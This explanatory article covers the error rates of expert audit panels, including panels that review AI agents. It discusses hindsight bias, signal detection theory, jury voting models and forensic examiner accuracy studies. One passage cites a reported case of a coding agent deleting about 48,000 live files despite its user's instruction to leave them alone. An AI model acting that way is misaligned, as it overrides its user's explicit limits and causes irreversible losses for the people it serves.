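# The accuracy of expert panels in audits: error rates, quality of evidence and hindsight bias

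## What an audit panel decides and how its errors are counted

Audits and incident reviews often end with a few experts reading records and deciding whether a person or a system broke a rule. Hospitals review deaths this way, and police oversight boards review complaints. Firms that run AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a file system) now have to do the same. A panel's accuracy depends on how often it finds violations that took place and how often it reports violations that did not. Few researchers have measured either for audits of AI systems, so much of the evidence comes from forensic science, medicine, law and financial auditing.

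### A deleted file

Suppose a small charity uses an AI agent to keep its shared folders in order. The office manager types an instruction to clear out the old drafts in the grants folder, but not to delete anything still in use without asking first. At 14:06 the agent deletes a spreadsheet called budget_v3. It was the only copy of the figures for a funding application, and the charity misses the deadline. The manager doesn't remember the agent asking about the file. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a similar case, known from a Reddit post that has since been deleted. A coding agent deleted about 48,000 live files after its user had told it to leave the originals alone.

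The charity appoints a panel, meaning two or more reviewers whose judgements combine into one decision. This panel consists of an engineer, a lawyer and a compliance officer. Each receives the same file of records on the case, called the audit packet. It contains the manager's instruction, the agent's own log, the file server's log, the agent's settings and an incident report that opens with the missed deadline. The agent's log has a gap from 14:02 to 14:09 because the logging service crashed. The server's log shows the deletion, but any question the agent asked the manager, and her answer, would have appeared only in the agent's log.

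An adverse finding is a decision that the violation took place. Each reviewer can vote for one, vote against it, or answer "cannot tell". The engineer votes for an adverse finding because the packet contains no question to the manager. So does the compliance officer, who thinks anyone could have seen that the charity would need a budget file in the grants folder. The lawyer answers "cannot tell" because the question might be in the missing seven minutes. The charity uses majority rule, so the panel finds against the agent. Other voting rules would produce different errors.

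In fact, the agent did ask, at 14:04. The manager tapped "yes" on her phone on the way to a meeting and forgot about it. The panel has made a false conviction, which is an adverse finding in a case where no violation took place.

The packet was decent by current standards. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say investigators should have activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. The charity had set up most of this, but the packet was missing the seven minutes of records that contained the answer.

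The engineer mistook a missing record for a missing event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a rule against this. When the violation is an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, an auditor can establish it only if the record that should hold the approval is complete for the relevant period. In the paper's teaching case, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment, and an auditor finds no approval for two such emails. For the first, the approval server's log is complete, so the lack of an approval establishes a violation. For the second, the server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration, so the verdict is "undecidable".

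Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) include the same option in *Auditable Agents*, where checking a rule against a record can return comply, violate or undecidable. They also prove that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field that is missing from every step that could have supplied it, however many other events the log contains. For the charity, the missing field is the manager's answer.

Police oversight bodies have long had a "cannot tell" finding. Boston's civilian review board has nine members and needs a two-thirds vote for any finding. Under the *CRB Findings Definitions* (2025) of Boston's Office of Police Accountability and Transparency, "not sustained" means that the investigation failed to prove or disprove the allegation. The California Highway Patrol's *Complaint Findings* (1999), a chapter of its manual, allows an investigator to use "undetermined" only when the evidence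 does not tip the balance in either direction, for example to 51%, so a reviewer who leans 55 to 45 has to choose a definite finding.

### What happened, whether it broke the rule, and whether it was deliberate

Reviewers tend to merge questions that need different evidence. The server's log is enough to establish that the agent deleted the file, but deciding whether the deletion broke the instruction requires knowing what the agent asked and what the manager replied. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes this as a common weakness of agent records, in which a tool history may show that a message was sent but not which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the action. Developers keep these records to debug the software, and they can be complete for that purpose.

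New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), which examines complaints against police officers, distinguishes between whether an act occurred and whether it was allowed. The CCRB's *Explanation of the Investigation Process* gives the example of a man who says that an officer frisked him. If the frisk did not occur, the complaint is "unfounded". If it occurred and the law allowed it, the finding is "within NYPD guidelines", and if the law did not allow it, "substantiated". The California Highway Patrol uses "exonerated" both for an officer who did not do the thing and for one who did it properly, so the number of exonerations cannot be used to work out how many of the alleged acts took place. It does, however, have a separate finding of "unintentional error" for an act that resulted from an honest mistake, such as when an officer new to the area sends a motorist the wrong way.

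It is harder to ask whether an AI agent did something deliberately, and harder still to answer. Ezell and colleagues sort agents' failures into observation, understanding, decision-making and execution, but they treat these as visible flaws in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mental state behind them. They also warn that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its actions. A panel does better to ask whether the agent's reasoning mentioned the manager's condition before the deletion, which can be answered from records. If the condition never came up, the failure looks like one of observation. If it came up and the agent deleted the file anyway without asking, the failure was in the decision. In the charity's case, the relevant reasoning is missing along with everything else in the gap. Even with complete records, according to Zhao and colleagues,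 a panel cannot establish what a human approver understood or intended.

### Ambiguous evidence and ambiguous rules

The evidence is ambiguous when the records are consistent with more than one account of what happened. The charity's packet, for example, doesn't establish whether the agent asked, but a recovered log would show whether it did.

The rule is ambiguous when reviewers know what happened and still cannot say whether the rule covers it. Nobody had opened budget_v3 for five weeks, but an application due in four days depended on it, so even a perfect recording of everything the agent did would not settle whether the file was "still in use". Ezell and colleagues draw the same distinction between a request for "a concise summary", which leaves room for interpretation, and a request for a three-sentence summary. One remedy is to settle the interpretation in advance. Zhao and colleagues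 require an auditor to fix the version of the policy and the decision rule before any verdict. Nian and colleagues consider only rules that a machine can check, such as one that requires the user's approval before a given tool is used. To qualify, the manager's rule would need wording such as "Ask before deleting any file that someone has opened in the last 90 days".

A single label can hide which kind of ambiguity stopped a panel from reaching a decision. The CCRB's *Investigation Results* reserves "unable to determine" for cases where the evidence is too thin to show whether the officer committed misconduct. In the board's worked example, the frisk certainly happened and only its justification is in doubt, but the label could also cover doubt about whether the frisk happened. If a panel records which question it could not answer, the organisation can tell whether to fix its logs or its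 rules.

The distinction also affects how errors are counted. When the evidence is ambiguous, the agent still either asked or didn't, so the panel's answer is right or wrong. But if the rule itself is ambiguous, there is no correct answer until someone decides what the rule means. Two reviewers can understand the packet perfectly and still disagree about what "in use" means, and it would be odd to count either answer as an error.

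### The error rates and the base rate

Once each case has a true answer, two rates describe a panel's accuracy. The true-positive rate is the share of real violations that receive an adverse finding, and the miss rate is the share that do not. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that receive an adverse finding, and the true-negative rate is the share that do not. "Cannot tell" counts as no adverse finding. A panel that gave this answer in every case would therefore have true-positive and false-positive rates of zero, which is a reason to report the share of "cannot tell" answers alongside the two rates.

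The chance that a particular adverse finding is right depends on the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed cases in which a violation actually took place. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 packets, 20 of which contain a violation, so the base rate is 2%. The panel's true-positive rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

| | Violation took place | No violation | Total |
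|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse finding | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No adverse finding | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The panel catches 16 of the 20 violations and convicts falsely in 98 of the 980 clean cases. Of its 114 adverse findings, 16 are right, or 14%. In general, with base rate *b*, true-positive rate *TPR* and false-positive rate *FPR*:

share of adverse findings that are right = (*b* × *TPR*) / (*b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*)

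A false-positive rate of 10% means that the panel wrongly flags 10% of clean cases. Because there are 49 clean cases for every violation, only 14% of its adverse findings are correct, not 90%. Catching the last four violations as well would raise that share only to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% instead would raise it to 62%.

The base rate can affect the reliability of adverse findings as much as the panel's skill does. If half of the packets contained a violation, the same panel with the same two rates would be right in 89% of its adverse findings. A test in which half the packets contain violations can therefore make a panel's findings look far more trustworthy than they will be in an organisation where violations are rare. If someone screens cases before they reach the panel, violations are more common among the packets than in the organisation's activity as a whole, so adverse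 findings are more reliable than the organisation-wide rate would suggest. Usually nobody knows the exact base rate among the packets.

Overall accuracy, the share of all packets decided correctly, is a poor summary of a panel's performance here. The panel in the table decides 898 of 1,000 packets correctly, or 89.8%, but a panel that never made an adverse finding would get 98% right while missing every packet that warranted one.

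### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The charity's incident report opened with the missed deadline, which the agent could not have known about at 14:06. Knowing the outcome can distort a review in two ways.

Hindsight bias is judging an event to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. An example is the compliance officer's remark that anyone could have seen the file would be needed. The agent was looking at a spreadsheet that had "v3" in its name, was in a folder of drafts, and had not been opened for five weeks.

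Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. A reviewer commits it if they accept that nothing visible to the agent marked the file as important, but still condemn the deletion because it lost the charity a grant. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) illustrate how this differs from hindsight bias with the example of a patient who dies in a risky operation. Hindsight bias makes the death seem more predictable than it was, while outcome bias lowers people's opinion of the surgeon or the decision to operate. They add that outcome bias depends on whether the result was good or bad, whereas knowing the result is enough for hindsight bias.

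A panel can check its finding by imagining a different outcome. If the charity had kept a backup and met its deadline, the agent's conduct up to 14:06 would have been the same, so the finding should be the same.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant, however. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguish what only the actor knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. When the judge cannot see what the actor knew, a bad result is some evidence about it. The missed deadline shows that the file mattered, which makes it slightly more likely that the agent could have found signs of its importance. Once the packet contains everything the agent had read, the deadline adds nothing to the question of how well the agent decided. Baron and Hershey also accept that, as a general rule, it makes sense to punish more severely when the consequences are worse, but a panel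 can consider the penalty after it has made its finding. Panels seldom get practice with decisions that turned out well because, as Baron and Hershey remark, commissions of inquiry do not usually examine them.

### Agreement and confidence

The agreement between the engineer and the compliance officer is weak evidence that their finding is correct, because both read the same incomplete packet and treated a missing record as a missing event. Another ten reviewers who did the same would have reached the same finding. Similarly, three reviewers who clear every packet agree perfectly but miss all 20 violations.

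Disagreement between reviewers is more informative than agreement. If a case has one true answer and two reviewers give opposite findings, one of them is wrong. If that happens in 30% of cases, their average accuracy cannot be above 85%. If they always agree, their average accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Confidence has a similar problem. If the engineer says she is 90% certain, that figure is accurate only if nine in ten of the findings she makes with that certainty are right, and nobody can check this without cases whose true answers are known. A panel that felt 90% sure of each of the 114 adverse findings in the table would be right about 14% of the time. An incomplete packet can even make a reviewer more certain. The only entry that contradicted the engineer's account was in the missing seven minutes, so nothing in the packet conflicted with her account.

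## What theory predicts about weak evidence, thresholds and voting

The charity's panel read a packet with a seven-minute gap, and one reviewer judged the agent with the missed deadline in mind. Either problem can lead to a false conviction, but they need different remedies. Signal detection theory, a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, helps to tell them apart because weak evidence and a bias towards guilt change a panel's two error rates in different ways.

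### Apparent guilt and the distance d′

Suppose a reviewer reads each packet and forms an impression of how guilty the agent looks. In the simplest model, apparent guilt follows one bell curve (a normal distribution) among clean cases and another of the same width among violations. Violations look guiltier on average, but the curves overlap, so some clean cases look guiltier than some violations.

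The scale is arbitrary, so we can set zero at the average clean case and use one standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's width, as the unit. The distance of the average violation above zero is called d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, violations look exactly like clean cases and the reviewer can only guess, while at 4 the curves barely overlap.

The reviewer votes for an adverse finding whenever apparent guilt exceeds a decision threshold, *c*. The false-positive rate is therefore the part of the clean curve that lies above *c*, and the true-positive rate is the part of the violation curve that lies above *c*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then

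*FPR* = Φ(−*c*)

*TPR* = Φ(d′ − *c*)

To get d′ from a pair of observed rates, run Φ backwards. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. That makes *z*(*TPR*) equal to d′ − *c* and *z*(*FPR*) equal to −*c*. Subtracting one from the other gives

d′ = *z*(*TPR*) − *z*(*FPR*)

The threshold cancels out, so d′ can be used to measure discrimination. A panel that catches 80% of violations and flags 10% of clean cases has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A stricter panel that catches 50% of violations and flags 1.7% of clean cases has the same d′. It separates violations from clean cases equally well but requires stronger evidence before flagging a case.

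As the threshold falls from very high to very low, the true-positive and false-positive rates both rise from 0% to 100%. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and better discrimination bends the curve towards the top left corner, where a panel would catch every real case without any false convictions. The table gives some points on the curves for d′ = 1 and d′ = 2.

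| False-positive rate | True-positive rate if d′ = 1 | True-positive rate if d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 37% |
| 10% | 39% | 76% |
| 20% | 56% | 88% |
| 50% | 84% | 98% |

A panel that is poor at telling violations from acceptable conduct can't become accurate just by being more cautious. At a d′ of 1, reviewers who lower their false-positive rate to 1% will miss about nine violations in ten.

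The AUROC, the area under this curve, is the chance that a random violation looks more suspicious than a random clean case. Under the bell-curve assumptions it equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.76 for a d′ of 1 and 0.92 for a d′ of 2. Testers can estimate it without assuming any particular distribution. They ask reviewers to rate how suspicious each packet is, pair every violation with every clean case, and calculate the share of pairs in which the violation has the higher rating, counting ties as half. This requires graded ratings, because yes-or-no votes give only one point on the curve. The AUROC also averages over thresholds that no sensible panel would use, such as one that flags half of all clean cases, so two panels with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

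### Weak evidence and a lowered threshold

Missing records make the two curves overlap more, because without a complete log even a careful reader may be unable to tell a case in which the agent asked permission from one in which it didn't.

Suppose d′ falls from 2 to 1 because the logging is poor, and the reviewers lower their threshold to keep catching 80% of violations. Their false-positive rate rises from about 12% to 44%. Among 1,000 packets of which 20 contain violations, false positives rise from about 120 to 430, and the share of adverse findings that are correct drops from 12% to 4%. No other threshold would restore both of the original rates, since holding the false-positive rate at 12% would mean catching only 44% of the violations.

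If reviewers become more willing to convict while the evidence stays the same, both the true-positive and false-positive rates rise. Knowledge of a bad outcome might cause this by making every packet look somewhat worse, which has the same effect on the rates as a lower threshold. With a d′ of 1 and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the true-positive rate is 69% and the false-positive rate is 31%. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation raises the rates to 84% and 50%, while d′ stays at 1.

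Someone who tested this panel only on packets with real violations would see its score rise from 69% to 84% and might conclude that knowing the outcome had made the reviewers more perceptive. Testing it on clean packets would show that the reviewers also convicted more often when there was no violation. Damage from bias is also easier to undo than damage from missing evidence. Reviewers who have become too ready to convict can in principle become stricter again, or the organisation can remove the source of the bias. But if nobody kept a log, telling reviewers to be careful will not supply the missing evidence.

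Real biases may not fit this division neatly. A damning incident report could make clean cases look much worse while hardly affecting violations that already looked bad. The curves would move closer together, so the report would lower both d′ and, in effect, the threshold. Measuring both rates with and without the report would show whether this happens.

### What a small shift does to the value of a finding

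*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) models what happens when fingerprint examiners lower their threshold after hearing something incriminating about a suspect. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with the suspect's print and reports an identification, an exclusion or "inconclusive". No numerical rule determines how similar the prints must be, so the examiner sets the threshold by judgement.

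Thompson fitted the model to results from an earlier test of examiners on prints whose true sources the researchers knew. He assumed that perceived similarity follows a bell curve for each kind of pair. Pairs from different people have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while pairs from the same finger have an average of 3.52 and a standard deviation of 1.54. The examiner reports an identification above 2.97, an exclusion below 1.21, and "inconclusive" in between. The same two-threshold model would suit a reviewer who can answer "cannot tell".

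Thompson measured the value of an identification by dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate. This likelihood ratio shows how many times more often examiners report an identification when the prints match than when they don't. At a threshold of 2.97 it was about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 cut it to around 250, and each further reduction of a quarter of a standard deviation roughly halved it again. At a threshold of 2, Thompson gives a true-positive rate of 0.88, a false-positive rate of 0.022 and a ratio of 38.7. (The parameters he prints imply a true-positive rate nearer 0.84, which barely changes the ratio.) The ratio falls because lowering the threshold multiplies the false-positive rate, which starts close to zero, but can add little to a true-positive rate that is already high.

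Thompson then modeled a very simple legal system that includes the examiner. An eyewitness identifies 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. The court convicts if both the witness and the examiner identify the suspect, and acquits if the witness doesn't or if the examiner reports an exclusion. If the witness identifies the suspect and the prints are inconclusive, it convicts half the time. With the strictest thresholds he tried, 3.5 for an identification and 1.75 for an exclusion, the court convicted 53.2% of the guilty and 0.61% of the innocent. With the loosest, 1.75 and 0, it convicted 76.4% of the guilty and 8.1% of the innocent. Moving from the strictest thresholds to the loosest therefore raised convictions of the guilty by about 44% and made convictions of the innocent about thirteen times as common.

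The value of that trade depends on the base rate and on how bad each error is. Thompson scored every correct verdict as +1, every false acquittal as −1 and every false conviction as −10. The strictest thresholds scored best when 10% of suspects were guilty, and the loosest scored best when 90% were. At 50%, the best pair of thresholds was 3.00 and 1.25, close to what the examiners in the original test had used.

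With these scores, a conviction is worthwhile only if the chance of guilt exceeds 11/13, or about 85%. If 2% of an audit panel's packets involve violations, reaching that threshold requires evidence about 270 times more likely to appear when a violation took place than when none did. With equal bell curves and a d′ of 2, only about 4% of violations would produce evidence that strong. With a d′ of 4, 73% would. An organisation that accepts roughly a ten-to-one weighting and has few violations should therefore expect a panel with weak evidence to make hardly any adverse findings. It needs better records to catch more violations while keeping that weighting.

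Thompson cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who disagrees that a court should maximise a score of this kind. Cheng argues that courts should first keep the risk to each innocent person acceptably low, whatever share of the suspects is guilty. On that view, a reviewer should not convict an agent on weaker evidence just because most agents that reach the panel have broken a rule. Thompson also notes some evidence that the public considers ten to one too high a ratio.

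The model also explains what forensic scientists call the criminalist's paradox. An examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed, and lowers the threshold as a result, may be right more often. But the jury also hears about the confession and, not knowing that it influenced the examiner, counts it twice. The same problem can arise when somebody else combines an audit panel's finding with other evidence. Suppose the charity's trustees know that the agent has wrongly deleted files before, and treat the panel's finding as a separate reason to blame it. If the panel has already allowed for that history, the trustees are counting it twice. A panel that makes the final decision itself has a better case for considering the base rate, as long as it does so openly.

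Thompson presents this as a conceptual illustration and does not claim that his conviction rates match any real court's. Little is known about where examiners set their thresholds in casework, and they may set them differently when they know they are being tested. The fingerprint numbers also shouldn't be applied to audits, because clear prints may be much easier to classify correctly than ambiguous packets. In the earlier example with a d′ of 1, the likelihood ratio falls only from 2.2 to 1.7 when the threshold drops by half a standard deviation. The fall is smaller because an adverse finding was such weak evidence to begin with.

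### Combining three votes

One response to an unreliable reviewer is to appoint more. Suppose three reviewers each catch 69% of violations and flag 31% of clean cases, and their errors are independent, so that among cases with the same true answer, one reviewer's mistake does not change the chance of another's. The majority convicts when all three reviewers or exactly two vote for an adverse finding. If each reviewer votes to convict with probability *p*, the majority convicts with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

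| What an adverse finding requires | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The vote of a single reviewer working alone | 69% | 31% |
| At least one vote out of three | 97% | 67% |
| A majority of three | 77% | 23% |
| All three votes | 33% | 3% |

Three independent votes improve discrimination, raising d′ from 1 to about 1.5 under each of the three voting rules. Choosing a rule works like setting a threshold. Requiring unanimity suits an organisation that is worried about false convictions, but the panel would miss two in three violations. At a base rate of 2%, about 4% of a single reviewer's adverse findings would be right, compared with 7% of a majority panel's and 19% of a unanimous panel's.

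A vote discards information about how suspicious each reviewer finds a packet. If the three instead rated their suspicion of each packet and the panel applied a midpoint threshold to the average rating, independent errors would partly cancel and d′ would rise to √3, or 1.73. The panel would then catch 81% of violations and flag 19% of clean cases, both better than the rates under majority vote.

All of these gains depend on the reviewers' errors being independent. If all three reviewers err on the same packets, they always vote together, and every rule in the table gives 69% and 31%.

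### Condorcet's theorem and the shared packet

The classic argument for larger panels is a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses make a correct majority more likely.

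For majority voting to make an audit panel more accurate, its members must be right more than half the time both when there is a violation and when there isn't. Members who convict too readily can fail the second condition. If reviewers vote independently and each flags 60% of clean cases, a majority vote of three will convict 65% of those cases. The figure rises to 75% with eleven reviewers and approaches 100% as more are added.

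Keeping reviewers apart stops them from influencing one another, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, votes can still be correlated if they have common causes. Reviewers may share evidence, professional concepts and methods, or even a noisy room. If one reviewer gets a case wrong, it is more likely that something they share was misleading, and so that the others are wrong too.

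*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) shows how Condorcet's result changes when jurors share evidence. In the model, the facts of the case produce one body of evidence, and every juror votes on that evidence alone. An ideal reader doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. Each juror has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal reader, and the jurors' errors of interpretation are independent. As the jury grows, its majority verdict becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader's. But the ideal reader can be wrong, for instance when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. The chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches, but cannot exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

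Suppose that 10% of packets are misleading, whether or not there was a violation, and that each reviewer agrees with the ideal reader 80% of the time. A single reviewer is then right in 74% of cases, a majority of three in 82%, and a majority of eleven in 89%. No panel, however large, is right in more than 90%. If eleven reviewers had the same 74% accuracy but made independent errors, their majority would be right in 96% of cases, and adding more reviewers would bring accuracy ever closer to 100%.

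Dietrich and List (2004) prove in the published version of the paper that, because of this ceiling, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt "beyond reasonable doubt", depending on how much certainty that standard requires. If 10% of packets are misleading, as before, and the base rate of violations is 2%, then among 1,000 packets, 18 of the 20 violations will look like violations to the ideal reader, and so will 98 of the 980 clean cases. Even if a thousand reviewers unanimously found against the agent, the chance that they were right would be about 16%.

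Another problem was that two members of the charity's panel misread the packet. An ideal reader would have answered "cannot tell", as the lawyer did. If most people in the organisation would make the same mistake, the assumption that each reviewer is more likely than not to read the packet correctly is false, and adding reviewers does not help. Reviewers with different training might make different mistakes, which is a reason to mix engineers with lawyers. No mix of reviewers could have learned from the packet that the manager had said "yes", though someone might have found her answer on her phone.

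### Strategic voting under unanimity

The 3% false-positive rate for unanimous panels also depends on every reviewer voting for what they personally believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that strategic jurors will not do this, and that they may then convict more innocent people under a unanimity rule than under other rules.

Suppose each of twelve jurors has a private piece of evidence that points the right way 69% of the time. Half of all defendants are guilty, and every juror wants to convict when guilt is more likely than innocence. One juror's evidence suggests innocence. If a conviction must be unanimous, that juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven each voted according to their own evidence, there are eleven pieces of evidence for guilt and one for innocence, and the odds of guilt are roughly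 3,000 to one. The juror should therefore vote guilty, since the vote makes no difference in any other case.

If every juror reasoned like this and always voted guilty, the votes would carry no information and this reasoning would no longer hold. In the stable outcome, jurors with evidence of guilt vote guilty, and those with evidence of innocence sometimes do too. In this example, a jury of three would convict 49% of the guilty and 15% of the innocent, compared with 33% and 3% if all three voted honestly. A jury of twelve would convict 51% of the guilty and 21% of the innocent, so enlarging the jury makes false convictions more common, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed was possible. If only seven of the twelve votes were required, the jury would convict 87% of the guilty and 4% of the innocent.

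Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument in a laboratory. They gave groups of three or six people a problem analogous to a jury's, required either a majority or unanimity to convict, and varied whether the groups could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. The experiment therefore supports the claim about individual voting much more strongly than the recommendation against unanimity.

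Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, extends the models to include mistrials and communication between jurors. In the original argument, a single vote for innocence produces an acquittal, so a juror's vote changes the result only when the other eleven vote for guilt. If an acquittal must be unanimous too, and any split means a mistrial, a vote can also change the result when the other eleven vote for innocence. A juror then has less reason to assume that the others have all seen evidence of guilt.

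Audit panels are even further from the original model, because their members read the same packet, usually discuss it, and differ mostly in how they interpret it. A milder version of the problem could still arise. Under a unanimity rule, the charity's lawyer might reason that her "cannot tell" matters only if both of her colleagues have voted to convict, and that two careful people would do so only if they had noticed something she had missed. She would then vote to convict too, even though they had noticed only the same gap in the log that she had.

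## Forensic examiners tested on cases with known answers

Applying the voting models requires real error rates, and the largest direct measurements of expert error come from forensic science. Like audit reviewers, fingerprint and firearms examiners judge whether imperfect evidence supports an accusation. They have also taken large tests on cases with known answers, which most auditors have not.

In black box studies, researchers give working examiners pairs of fingerprints or bullets whose true sources the researchers know. They score only the answers, not how the examiners reached them, so the results reflect training, equipment, method and skill together. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), the FBI turned to this design after it arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American from Oregon, in 2004 because its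 examiners had wrongly matched him to a fingerprint associated with the Madrid train bombings. An FBI committee recommended black box testing two years later.

### Two large fingerprint tests

A latent print is a mark left unintentionally on an object, and it is often smudged or partial. An examiner first decides whether it is good enough to use and, if it is, chooses between an identification (same source), an exclusion (different sources) and "inconclusive". Deciding that two prints from different sources share a source is the equivalent of a false conviction.

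For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), a team from the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation, tested 169 examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each examiner received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. To make the different-source pairs difficult, the team chose them from searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people, which return the prints most similar to the latent print. The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of different-source pairs, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of same-source pairs, and 85% of the examiners made this error at least once, although 65% said they were not aware of having ever made it since their training.

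Forensic scientists call the 7.5% the false-negative rate. The miss rate used for audit panels would be higher, because it would also treat same-source pairs that examiners called inconclusive as misses.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a second test, run in 2022 with a newer and larger FBI database that can return closer lookalikes. The test assigned each of 156 examiners 20 same-source and 80 different-source pairs. To and Cuellar (2026) explain in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that the examiners did not know these proportions and could not skip a pair, but that some never finished, which left 14,224 responses.

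| Answer | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

If we count an identification as an adverse finding and any other conclusion as no adverse finding, these examiners had a true-positive rate of 62.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%. In the simple bell-curve model, that is a d′ of about 3.2 with a very strict threshold. The strict threshold meant that they almost never identified the wrong person, but also that they failed to identify more than a third of the real matches. The researchers found no sign that the larger database had increased false identifications.

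The National Institute of Justice describes the 2011 false-positive rate as one error in every 1,000 identifications, but the share of identifications that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which is the share of pairs that come from the same source. In the 2022 test, one pair in five had the same source, and a little over 1% of identifications were wrong. If only one pair in fifty had the same source, about one identification in seven would be wrong at the same true-positive and false-positive rates.

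### How much depends on a few examiners

One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2022 test. Without that person, the false-positive rate would have been less than half as high.

Firearms examiners show the same pattern on a larger scale. A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and examiners compare these marks under a microscope. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) tested 173 volunteer examiners on 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. In each, the examiner compared one questioned item with two items fired from a known gun of the same make and model. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using guns whose parts were mostly made one after another on the production line, and steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly.

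The examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.7% of different-source bullets and 0.9% of different-source cartridge cases. They wrongly ruled out a match for 2.9% of same-source bullets and 1.8% of same-source cartridge cases. About 80% of the examiners made no errors with bullets, while 13 people made 54 of the study's 112 errors. The worst performer on different-source bullets wrongly declared a match for 4 out of 18.

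Because of this spread, Monson and colleagues used a model that gives each examiner a personal error rate, instead of the usual assumption that all examiners have the same chance of error. They then estimated the average across examiners. For false identifications of bullets, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 0.3% to 1.4%. The average is the chance of error for an examiner picked at random, and most examiners will do better than this while a few do much worse.

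Credentials did little to predict which examiners were less accurate. Monson and colleagues found no correlation between errors and either years of experience or type of training. In the 2011 fingerprint study, certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones, with about the same false-negative rate, but length of experience made no significant difference.

A short test doesn't reliably identify error-prone examiners. Examiners in the 2011 study saw an average of 33 different-source pairs each, and someone who falsely identifies 1% of such pairs would have a 72% chance of judging 33 without a false identification. An organisation that appoints three reviewers to an audit panel therefore can't assume they are as accurate as the average for their profession, and it would have to test each of them on many cases with known answers to find out.

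### What a second independent examination catches

The 2011 test had no checking step, but an average of 23 examiners judged each pair, so the researchers could estimate what a second examiner would have done. No two examiners made the same false identification. A table in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) shows that other examiners judged the six pairs that led to these errors 143 times in total, and none of them made an identification. Six errors are not many, but 143 second opinions are reasonable evidence that an independent check catches this kind of mistake. No two examiners made the same false identification in the 2022 test either.

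*Latent Print Examiner Accuracy During Comparison Training* reports similar results from an earlier training exercise. The 92 participants with more than a year's experience made 5,861 identifications, of which 61 were incorrect, 59 of them because of clerical slips. Sixteen independent reviewers checked the errors and confirmed none of them.

Wrong exclusions are harder to catch. After about seven months, Ulery and colleagues retested 72 examiners from the 2011 study on 25 pairs each had already judged, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. The researchers estimate that a different examiner would have repeated 19%. Part of this difference arises because errors are concentrated among weaker examiners, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be better than the person who made the mistake.

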